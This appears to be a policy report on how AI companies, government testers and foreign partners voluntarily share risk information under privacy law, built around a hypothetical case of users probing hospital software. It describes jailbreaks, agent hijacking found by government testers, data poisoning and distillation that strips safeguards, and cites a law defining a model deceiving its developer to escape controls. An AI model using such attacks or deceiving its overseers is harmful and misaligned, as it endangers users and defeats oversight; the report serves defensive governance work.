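# Voluntary sharing of AI risk information between governments, companies and international partners under privacy law

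## The parties, the information and the basic terms

AI companies, the public bodies that test or oversee their models, and those bodies' foreign counterparts share information about dangerous capabilities, misuse, security flaws and near misses. They share much of it through voluntary channels, which are agreed routes for sending risk information that the sender has no legal duty to share. Some of the information is about identifiable people, mostly users of AI systems, and privacy law limits who may send what to whom in those cases.

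In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an AI company's monitoring software flags several accounts whose users are asking its model to look for flaws in a program that hospitals use to store patient records. The prompts contain parts of the program's code, and two of the accounts share a payment card. The company doesn't know who the users are. They may be criminals preparing an extortion, students, or a security firm that a hospital has hired to test its systems. The company can close the accounts and tighten its safeguards without asking anyone. It is harder to decide whether the company may also warn the program's maker, the hospitals, a rival AI company or a government, and the answer depends on what the warning contains.

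Companies already make such decisions routinely. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations, from spyware to dating fraud, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In each case Anthropic shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", and most of the legal difficulty is in deciding when sharing is appropriate. The cases also show how hard it can be to tell a researcher from a criminal. One attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws, from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted.

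### Who is involved

AI companies hold most of the evidence of AI risk, but how much each one holds depends partly on how it releases its model. A company can see what users ask if it offers the model only through its own website or programming interface, but if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it can't see what people do with copies they run elsewhere.

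A government AI body is a public office that tests or oversees advanced AI. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but its new name includes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main contact in the federal government for testing commercial systems. The work relies on voluntary agreements, such as those NIST announced in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

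The center is small and unsettled. An Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and said the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the reporter that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A company thinking of briefing the center therefore has reason to wonder who else will read the briefing.

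Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute, which tests models but does not regulate them. The European Union's AI Office does both. According to *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, the Office can request information from model providers and apply sanctions under the EU's AI Act. A company that volunteers information to the Office is therefore giving it to its regulator.

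Security agencies protect networks and infrastructure, whatever software the attacker used. The main one in the United States is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which issued a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems (CISA, 2025). The flaw in the hospital program could also go to Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse that collects reports of software vulnerabilities from many senders, sorts them and coordinates repairs. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the administration had not said at the launch how it would protect sensitive data.

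The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that brings together Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, these companies signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement. Companies in other industries exchange threat information through member organisations called information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), such as Health-ISAC for hospitals. The White House ordered an equivalent for AI in 2025, but in February 2026 a CISA official could not say when it would be completed (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026).

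Foreign counterparts are the equivalent offices in other countries. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union announced a network of AI safety bodies to exchange findings on models and monitor incidents. *AI Safety Institutes* lists the obstacles to this cooperation: doubts about whether a partner will keep information secure, mismatched legal mandates, and large differences in technical skill.

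### What the information says about people

Evaluation results contain the least personal information. A score for how well a model finds software flaws describes the model, and the results mention people only incidentally, such as testers named on a cover page.

Vulnerabilities and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) are mostly technical too. A useful notice about the hospital program would give the product, the version and the faulty function. Jailbreaks need a little more care because they are often texts that users wrote, and may include a name or a workplace.

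An incident account describes what happened, in what order and through whose actions. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers record every safety incident, including the actors involved, the causes and the response, and also describe near misses. Such a record will usually mention users, victims or employees unless an editor removes those references.

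Misuse patterns summarise the behaviour of many accounts. Anthropic matched 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a long-standing catalogue of attackers' methods. A count of techniques across all 832 accounts doesn't identify anyone, but a reader who knows which security firm was testing the program in the hospital case might well recognise someone from the same count across that case's handful of accounts.

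Account identifiers, such as e-mail and IP addresses, payment details and online handles, are useful only because they point to someone. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes rival laboratories that collected Claude's answers in bulk, which is a way to copy a model's abilities. Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses and request metadata, and in some cases industry partners confirmed that they had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Partners can hardly make that comparison if the sender has removed everything that distinguishes one actor from another.

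Conversations with a model reveal the most personal information, often about people who never used it. According to Anthropic's September report, one espionage group used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Logs of such work can contain the victims' details as well as the attacker's instructions.

The amount of personal data in a record is a poor guide to how dangerous the record is. The results of a biological weapons evaluation may name nobody and still need tighter security than anything else a company holds, because malicious actors could intercept them, as Kolt and colleagues note. Privacy law closely governs a customer's e-mail address, though the address would help no one build a weapon. A channel for sharing risk information therefore needs separate checks for personal data and for dangerous content.

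### Sharing, reporting and response

People in the field often use "sharing", "reporting" and "response" interchangeably. In May 2026 the industry's own body tried to pull them apart. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) compares them on four points, given here in slightly adapted form:

| | Information sharing | Mandatory reporting | Incident response |
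|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing, ahead of any particular event | After a defined event, within a set time | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |
| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Companies, regulators, oversight bodies | The company's own teams and the affected parties |

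The hospital case could involve all three within a day. Closing the accounts and working out what the users found is incident response, for which NIST has published key practices aimed at AI training and evaluation. Telling other AI companies about the technique is information sharing. If the facts met a law's definition of a reportable incident, the company would also have to report it to the authority that law names, on that authority's timetable.

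The word "reporting" can refer to mandatory or voluntary disclosure. The Forum acknowledges that a company can report to a regulator voluntarily, and Kolt and colleagues call their whole scheme "responsible reporting" although one of its two versions is voluntary. Reporting is mandatory when the company has a duty to disclose. That duty also matters under privacy law, because it gives the company a legal justification that a company sharing voluntarily lacks.

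The Frontier Model Forum wants companies to share near misses and other early warnings through voluntary channels. It warns against arrangements that accidentally trigger reporting duties, because companies will say less if they expect a conversation to lead to a regulatory filing. The Forum represents the firms that would have to file, and it told a NIST workshop that it takes no part in mandatory reporting, so its preference for narrow duties is unsurprising, but the incentive it describes is plausible. It also warns that an authority receiving reports may have no staff able to act on them. This supports the industry's position less clearly, because it applies just as much to a voluntary channel.

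### Why companies share and why they hold back

The best reason to share information is that no company sees a whole attack. People banned by one AI company can open accounts with another, and the AI company usually cannot repair the software under attack. Sharing also has to be fast. In one intrusion that Anthropic describes, attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, so a warning to the maker of the hospital program would have to arrive early to be of any use.

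Governments can also do things that companies cannot. For example, Kolt and colleagues describe national security experts who learn of a new cyber or biological capability and propose further tests. For exchanges between developers, they suggest a rule of reciprocity, under which only those who contribute information receive any, to give developers a reason to take part. The practical benefits of sharing are less well documented. The Frontier Model Forum says the first year of its agreement led to concrete safety and security improvements at member firms, but its brief gives no figures.

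However, Kolt and colleagues list four worries a developer may have about disclosure. Rivals might learn trade secrets, and logs of real incidents are among the commercially sensitive material. Admitting a failure might damage the company's reputation or provide evidence for a lawsuit. Finally, a company that discloses when its competitors do not bears the risk alone.

Legal exposure is also a concern outside AI. The US Department of Homeland Security recently set up a new council for talks with operators of critical infrastructure, without the liability protections of its predecessor. In Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the organisation's chief security officer, Errol Weiss, argues that the government must deal with the legal exposures that keep companies from discussing sensitive incidents. Health-ISAC represents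 hospitals and would presumably be among the first to want the warning in the invented case.

Kolt and colleagues offer partial remedies. A developer could describe a hazardous use to its peers without revealing the model's architecture or training methods, and it could share some reports anonymously. These measures protect the company but not the user, whose e-mail address is just as identifying in a report from an anonymous developer. If the users in the hospital case turn out to be legitimate testers, the company may have put innocent people on a government's list of suspects, a harm that protecting trade secrets does not address.

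### The basic terms of privacy law

The basic terms come mainly from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British version. American law covers privacy in many separate statutes and uses different terms.

Personal data means information relating to a person who is identified or can reasonably be identified. The e-mail address on a flagged account usually qualifies. An IP address may also qualify, as may a prompt in which the user mentions working nights on a named hospital's IT desk, even without the user's name. The model's score on a hacking test is not personal data.

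The controller is the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used. When the AI company searches its consumer accounts for signs of misuse, it is the controller of that search and is responsible for it. If it sends the records to a security agency that then decides what to do with them, the agency becomes the controller of its copy, and the company remains responsible for the decision to send. If a security firm uses the model under a corporate contract, however, the AI company may hold the firm's prompts only on the firm's behalf, which gives it less freedom to reuse them.

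A legal ground is a reason for which the law permits the use of personal data. The GDPR's list includes the person's consent, a legal obligation, and the legitimate interests of the company or of someone else. A company can rely on a legal obligation only when the law requires it to report, so this ground does not cover voluntary disclosure. Asking suspected attackers for consent would tip them off. That often leaves legitimate interests, which require the company to weigh the hospitals' safety against the interests of the account holders.

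A transfer means sending personal data to a recipient in another country. If the company's Irish subsidiary sends the account records to CISA in Washington, it needs a legal ground for disclosing them and must also satisfy a separate set of rules because the records leave the European Union. Those rules do not apply if the subsidiary sends only a description of the software flaw that contains no personal data.

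A use restriction limits what a recipient may do with shared information. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement allows nine categories of use. For example, members may use shared information to improve threat detection, "solely for safety and security purposes". A member that learned of the hospital case through the Forum could look for the same technique on its own platform, but could not use the information to find sales leads. Such an agreement binds only those who sign it, so a government recipient needs its own undertaking or a statute to the same effect.

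These definitions leave much risk information outside privacy law, such as test scores, descriptions of flaws, attack techniques and advice on safeguards. Privacy law covers prompts and logs when they relate to an identifiable person, as account data usually do. It also covers staff names, which are easy to overlook because they don't seem sensitive. The engineer who spotted the flagged accounts and the contact at the hospital software's maker are identifiable people, and a work e-mail address that contains a name is personal data.

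The company in the hospital case could therefore send the program's maker a first warning that names the product, version, flaw and method of attack, with no personal data beyond a contact name. That would be enough to start a repair, but it would not help another AI company find the same users among its own customers.

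## Deciding what the channel carries

The company in the hospital case can send the program's maker a bare technical warning with almost no preparation. Before it sends more, such as the prompts or the shared payment card's details, it needs to know what recipients may do with the information. Members agree on this in the channel's scope, a short document that sets out the purpose, the categories of information, the detail allowed in each, the permitted uses and the exclusions.

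### A purpose that rules something out

The channel's purpose should be specific enough for an employee to see that some records don't belong there. "Improving AI safety" is too broad because it covers nearly everything an AI company knows. "Helping members detect and stop the use of AI models in serious cyberattacks" covers the hospital case but excludes a user's political opinions. A specific purpose also helps under privacy law. A company that relies on legitimate interests has to show why it needs each piece of personal data, which is hard if nobody has said what the data are for.

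For example, the White House commitments of 2023 had a purpose that ruled out very little. Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary promises, and Apple joined them in 2024. One was to share information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

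All 16 companies met the indicator for belonging to a forum that shares information, because they all belonged to a consortium run by NIST's testing center, then called the US AI Safety Institute. Wang and colleagues could not establish that members told each other about risks there, and only seven companies (43.8%) belonged to a forum that demonstrably shared information about risks. Nine (56.3%) showed that they shared information with other companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic (12.5%) showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the institute.

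These scores measure disclosure, so they may understate what companies did. The companies had not promised to publish evidence of their sharing, and some of it may have been confidential. Even so, a commitment that a company can meet by joining a consortium requires little. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

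Companies' own safety policies are often no firmer. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. On sharing information with peers and governments, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90% for specifying what they would share and with whom, while seven companies scored 25% or less. OpenAI scored 10%, although it was one of the two companies that Wang and colleagues credited with sharing with the government, so a company can share information even when its policy is weak. Policies can also weaken over time. In February 2025 xAI's framework committed the company to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but by August it said only that "we may notify" them. A channel can be voluntary to join and still have firm rules, which should say that members "will"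 share at least the core categories of information.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The most developed AI example is the agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent the preceding year defining the agreement's scope with its members' experts and lawyers. It had also practised on easier material, by alerting researchers at other firms to jailbreaks Anthropic had published and to OpenAI's threat reports.

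The agreement covers three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** in frontier models, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. Members may share information about suspected attackers and their methods, as well as cyber threat indicators.
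- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The hospital case only partly fits these categories. The model's ability to find flaws in medical software could be a capability of concern, and any jailbreak the users relied on would be a vulnerability. But the flaw in the hospital program is not a flaw in an AI model. The users may not count as a threat either, since their target is a hospital, and if the model did as they asked, they didn't manipulate it. A company that wanted to warn its peers about these users would have to argue for a broad reading of the categories. It would help to test a draft scope against a few realistic cases before signing.

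The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses for shared information. Members may use it to improve threat detection, monitoring systems and safeguards, to find weaknesses in their own systems, and to plan for incidents. They may also use it in model evaluations, safety research, internal safety policies and safety-specific model development. Most of these uses are explicitly limited to safety and security purposes.

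Two of these uses deserve particular care under privacy law. Threat detection includes "threat actor profiling", which often involves personal data because it builds up a picture of particular attackers. Model development includes generating artificial examples for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. If a shared jailbreak contains its author's name and a recipient trains a model on it, the recipient can't easily remove the name from the model. The Forum's public accounts of the agreement discuss intellectual property and antitrust law but not personal data. A new channel could improve on them by stating which uses justify sharing personal data, since profiling an attacker may require an account identifier but writing an internal policy does not.

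Outsiders know little about what has passed through the channel. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, requests in biology or cybersecurity that could serve legitimate or harmful ends. It planned to pilot sharing with AI companies outside the Forum and, as needed, to set up more channels that include governments.

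The update contains no count of exchanges, no example of a specific fix and no outside assessment. A reader cannot tell whether members share something every day or twice a year, whether one company supplies most of the material, or whether anyone has broken the limits on use. The members have good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, but that reason doesn't apply to totals. They could publish how many notices they sent in each category, how many led a recipient to change something and how many contained personal data.

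### Does copying a model belong in a safety channel?

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, the unauthorised copying of a model using its answers. The story relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. A fuller version, The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), reported that OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

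There is a safety argument for this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns that malicious actors could reproduce a model's core capabilities without its safeguards. If the original model refuses to help break into a hospital and the copy doesn't, the copy is dangerous whoever sells it. The companies also have a commercial motive. US officials estimate that copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit, according to The Star, and OpenAI complained to Congress that the Chinese company DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its work.

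The agreement's wording doesn't settle which cases of distillation the channel should carry. Someone who collects answers through hundreds of fake accounts is plausibly gaining unauthorised access. A paying customer who breaks the terms of service is a less obvious threat, and some distillation is legitimate, such as making a smaller version of a model with its owner's permission. It may help to ask whether members would be sharing a record for safety or only because the copied model would take sales from them. A campaign to harvest answers about writing attack code easily justifies sharing on safety grounds, but one that harvests customer-service dialogue probably doesn't. Many campaigns will fall in between, because a copier who wants general reasoning ability also gets some dangerous abilities. For those, the sender should at least have to write down the safety reason before sharing anyone's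 account details.

The scope should also exclude prices, customer lists and any joint decision about whom to serve. Competitors who discuss these subjects risk antitrust liability. Uncertainty about what antitrust law allows is a large enough concern that *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill to reduce it.

It is unclear how well the exchange works. *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*, published by The Information in late 2026, reported that Chinese developers were turning to Google's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to copy. If Google was receiving its rivals' warnings, those warnings did not prevent the shift, though there might have been more copying without them.

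### Narrow or broad scope

The main argument for a narrow scope is that people will use what they receive. The Frontier Model Forum says its three categories let it bring together the teams that work on those risks. It warns that a vague mandate can send participants too many reports of little relevance while the people who need a particular warning never get it. A narrow scope also raises fewer legal questions, because lawyers can examine a few kinds of record in advance instead of judging each new one under time pressure.

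However, a list of known risks will miss unknown ones. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the 12 companies scored 0% on commitments to look for unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Most of the frameworks concentrate on familiar dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, which also feature heavily in the Forum's categories. If a company's support staff noticed that long conversations with its model seemed to be reinforcing some users' delusions, that observation would have no obvious place in the Forum's channel. Yet several companies might each see this kind of early sign a few times and dismiss it.

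Experts who want more sharing don't necessarily want the same thing shared. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, began with a list of 60 possible security projects, drawn up with the help of five interviews. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers then converted the ratings to a steeper scale, on which a 5 counted for 100 points and a 4 for only 10. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and the researchers counted existing work on it. They calculated cost-effectiveness as

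average importance ÷ (average effort × (number of existing efforts + 1)).

"Information and incident sharing" came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Nobody at the workshop rated that item, though. The researchers created it afterwards by merging three projects with rather different scores:

| Project as the experts scored it | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Governments passing threat intelligence to AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 |
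| An organisation for sharing information, such as an ISAC for AI | 37.89 | 0.08 |
| Recommended protocols for sharing AI security incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 |

The high rank for importance comes from intelligence that governments would send to companies, the opposite direction from most proposals for AI incident sharing. The rank for cost-effectiveness comes from the protocols, which scored about seven times as high as a new organisation. The panels were small, the researchers recruited them through their own networks, and the scale is so steep that a few enthusiastic panellists can raise a project's score a lot. Some of the researchers work for a company that sells security assessments, but the conflict-of-interest statement doesn't list information sharing among the recommendations that would help its business. The figures are too rough to rank projects with similar scores, but they give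 some support to agreeing on what an incident report should contain before building an institution to receive it.

Gekker and colleagues want a scope precise enough to guide reporting and flexible enough to change as risks do. A channel could achieve both by allowing members to share account identifiers only in a few well-defined categories, and adding an open category for early warnings that must contain no personal data. The support staff's observation could go into the open category as a two-sentence description. If several companies recognised the problem, members could define a new category for it and decide what further detail they needed. The open category would attract some useless reports, and someone would have to check its free text for names, but a mistaken warning there would not put anyone under suspicion.

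### Details that would help an attacker

Even without any names in it, a working jailbreak is as useful to an attacker as to the engineer who has to block it, and the same goes for a demonstration of how to exploit the hospital program. Gekker and colleagues recommend access tiers and enforceable handling rules, so that sensitive material reaches only the participants who should have it. For a channel that covered the hospital case, the tiers might look like this:

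| Category | All participants receive | Only those who must fix or investigate receive | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Type of product and severity | Version, faulty function and, if necessary, a demonstration | Patient records |
| Jailbreaks | Type of technique and models affected | The prompt, without names | The rest of the conversation |
| Attackers | Methods and patterns of activity | Identifiers needed to find the same actor elsewhere | Data on unconnected customers |
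| Dangerous capabilities | The finding and how certain it is | The test method | Harmful instructions the model produced |
| Early warnings | A short description | Technical detail on request | All personal data |

How long a restriction should last depends on whether anyone can repair the weakness. Once the hospitals have installed the corrected program, details of the flaw are much less dangerous, and other developers can learn from them. A jailbreak for a model whose weights are public may keep working indefinitely on copies already downloaded. Nobody can repair the weaknesses in human biology that a pathogen exploits, so instructions for making one should stay out of the channel permanently. Government institutes that exchange findings with each other need separate rules on what they share, because some of their material may be classified.

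The channel is also a target, because a shared collection of jailbreaks would save a thief as much time as it saves defenders. Gekker and colleagues advise members to treat the sharing system as a high-value asset and secure it accordingly. Holding less in the system is safer still. For instance, the company that found a jailbreak can keep the full prompt and let recipients request it when they are ready to test a defence.

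### Where a voluntary report meets a legal duty

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition covers

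- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage;
- a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

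The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. According to Stelling and colleagues, companies can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice. The code sets deadlines for a first report: two days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five after a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, ten after a death, and 15 after other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

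While the users in the hospital case are only looking for flaws, the company probably has nothing to report under any of these rules. If they then attack a hospital in the European Union and a patient dies, the company would probably have ten days to report under the European code. California's definition probably would not cover a single death caused by criminals who misused a model.

The European deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a voluntary exchange can make that happen sooner. For example, the company might warn other AI companies on Monday about a technique it has seen, and one of them might reply on Thursday that the same code turned up in the attack on the hospital. The company would then have the fact it was missing, and an authority could argue that the deadline started running when the reply arrived, even if the legal team didn't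 read it for a week. The Monday message would also be dated evidence of what the company already knew.

A promise to share can also become a duty. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and, as Stelling and colleagues note, provides for fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that writes "we will notify the government" into its framework may therefore have created an obligation that California can enforce. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to write "may" instead of "will". It is also a reason to put firm sharing rules in the channel's agreement, where other members can hold the company to them.

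The Frontier Model Forum wants channels that don't trigger reporting duties by accident, but an agreement between companies cannot override a statute. The channel's scope can at least make clear that a message sent through it neither counts as a legal notification nor replaces one. It can also require each member to name someone who knows the reporting rules, reads outgoing notices before they are sent, and sees replies the day they arrive. The Forum complains that some deadlines seem to assume a company has already found the root cause. A company that hasn't found it can report the facts it has, say which ones it is still checking, and send the rest later.

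## Deciding who runs the channel

Once the company in the hospital case has written a notice that fits the agreed scope, someone has to receive it, check it and pass it on. The company could send the notice to one partner under a bilateral agreement, which is a contract between the two. It could post the notice to an exchange that member companies run together, as the Frontier Model Forum's members do. It could also give the notice to an independent intermediary, which neither competes with the company nor regulates it, or to a government clearinghouse such as Gold Eagle.

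The same notice carries different risks in each case. A rival could use it to win customers, and a regulator could open an investigation. The main differences are as follows:

| | Bilateral agreement | Member-run exchange | Independent intermediary | Government clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the raw material | The partner | Members, including competitors | The intermediary's staff | Agency staff, their contractors and perhaps other agencies |
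| Who can punish the sender | The partner, if it is a regulator | Other members, usually only by expulsion | Nobody directly, unless a regulator can obtain the reports | Any agency with enforcement powers that receives the report |
| Who pays | Each side covers its own costs | Members | A sponsor, often a government | Taxpayers |
| Speed | Hours or days, but to one recipient | Hours, if members have agreed the rules in advance | Slower, because staff check and edit each report | Fast for urgent reports, slow for the rest if a queue builds up |
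| How it tends to fail | Nobody else hears the warning | Members take more than they give | Senders stop trusting it | Reports overwhelm it, or companies fear how agencies will use them |

### What each structure is good for

A bilateral agreement is the easiest to set up because only two legal departments have to approve it, but it scales badly. Six companies would need 15 agreements to link every pair, and the 16 companies that made the White House commitments would need 120.

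A member-run exchange replaces all those contracts with one. Its members can discuss failures without a regulator present, and their engineers can question each other directly. But each member benefits from the others' warnings whether or not it sends any. The reciprocity rule suggested by Kolt and colleagues is meant to solve this problem. The members who pay for the exchange also decide who may join, so they can leave out small developers and the makers of affected products, such as the hospital program.

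An independent intermediary is most useful for information that embarrasses the sender. Its staff read the full report, remove the sender's name and pass on the lesson, as NASA does for American aviation. This takes time, and the intermediary usually can't make anyone fix the problem. It also depends heavily on its reputation, since companies will stop reporting to it if they learn that its sponsor or a court has obtained the original reports.

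A government clearinghouse can reach far more recipients than a company could, and it can compare a report with intelligence that no company has. But it gives the sender the least control of any structure over who reads the report next.

### Agreements with government testers

The American and British testing offices work through bilateral agreements. CAISI signed its first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, gaining access to their major new models before and after release. Agreements in May 2026 added Google, Microsoft and xAI. According to Giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, these companies agreed to share early versions of their models so that CAISI could assess the models' capabilities and security before public release.

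Under such agreements, the company hands over a model and gets back a list of its faults. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of this work in September 2025. OpenAI reported that the American center had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could take control about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

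The British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. It also tested Anthropic's safeguards alongside the American center. One jailbreak that the government testers built was so general that Anthropic changed the design of its safeguards instead of blocking only that jailbreak. The companies chose what to publish, and they had more reason to describe solved problems than unsolved ones. Even so, they described specific faults and repairs, which is more than the Frontier Model Forum has published about its own exchange.

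Testing agreements also raise few privacy problems, because the testers write their own prompts and the results contain almost nothing about the model's users. A testing agreement is therefore a sensible first step for a company that has never shared anything with a government. But an agreement about access to models may not specify what the office is allowed to do with customers' account records, so the company would need to add those terms before sending the hospital case through the same channel.

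Neither office regulates AI companies, but each belongs to a government that can investigate and prosecute them. The agreement should therefore specify which other agencies may read the results and for what purpose. This is a practical concern in Washington because former officials have described informal reporting to a White House office. The American center may also have too few staff to read a complicated report in the week it arrives, and a company that gets no reply will probably send less next time.

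### A recipient that also enforces the law

The EU AI Office has much more power over a sender. It can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model. The AI Act allows the European Commission, of which the Office is part, to fine such a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request.

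The Act also requires the Commission to keep confidential the trade secrets and other information it obtains. This protects the company from its competitors, but not from its regulator, the Office. If a company volunteers an account of a weak safeguard, the Office might use it to start a case against the company.

A company still has reasons to talk to the Office. Providers have to report the most serious incidents anyway, and a company that kept quiet about the early signs may then look worse than one that raised them. The Office can also see patterns across all the providers it supervises. But the Office's goodwill is not a legal protection, and a company shouldn't rely on it unless the Office has said in writing how it will treat voluntary reports.

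A cautious company could volunteer only descriptions that contain no personal data, such as the type of flaw and the method of attack, and hold the account records until the Office formally asks for them. A binding request legally obliges the company to answer, which is a firmer basis for disclosing personal data than choosing to help. However, this approach is slower and would be hard to defend if patients were already in danger.

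### Early access under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up two voluntary channels. One lets the government see new models early, and the other is a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

The order gave officials 60 days to design the early-access framework with AI developers. It has three parts:

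1. **Classification.** A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects military networks, decides this after consulting other officials. The decision depends on a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities.
2. **Access.** The developer can let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other "trusted partners". These partners get the model early too, so the government may see it well over a month before the public does.
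3. **Selection of partners.** The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

The order bars using these provisions to require developers to get a licence or permit before releasing a model. It also requires "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. It does not spell these terms out, and one of its final clauses states that it creates no right enforceable against the government. If an official passed a developer's test results to a competitor, the developer couldn't sue under the order. It would need a signed agreement or some other law to rely on, so the wording of the framework matters.

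Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. On August 4 they presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. Semafor pointed out that a company that had not attended a briefing could find it complicated to decide whether to opt in.

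Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether the administration had national security reasons or didn't want comments from outside experts.

Secrecy is easier to justify for the framework's test of cyber capabilities than for its confidentiality terms. Publishing the test would show developers how to stay just below the threshold, and might show attackers which abilities the government fears most. The confidentiality terms seem unlikely to help an attacker, and a small developer needs to know who may use its model, for what, and who pays if it leaks. Without that information, the developer can either stay out or accept terms that its larger rivals had a chance to discuss with the government. Staying out could hurt its business,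 because the order also allows participants to help decide who gets early access to new models.

The framework overlaps with CAISI's agreements. The order does not name CAISI, and it gives NIST, CAISI's parent, only a consultative role through the Secretary of Commerce. A company with a testing agreement may therefore deal with both a small civilian office and an intelligence agency about the same model, under different terms. It should find out whether results it gives to one will reach the other.

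### How Gold Eagle handles a vulnerability

The same order required the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle and said it had begun collecting information on vulnerabilities. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (called the Department of Defense until 2025) run it together.

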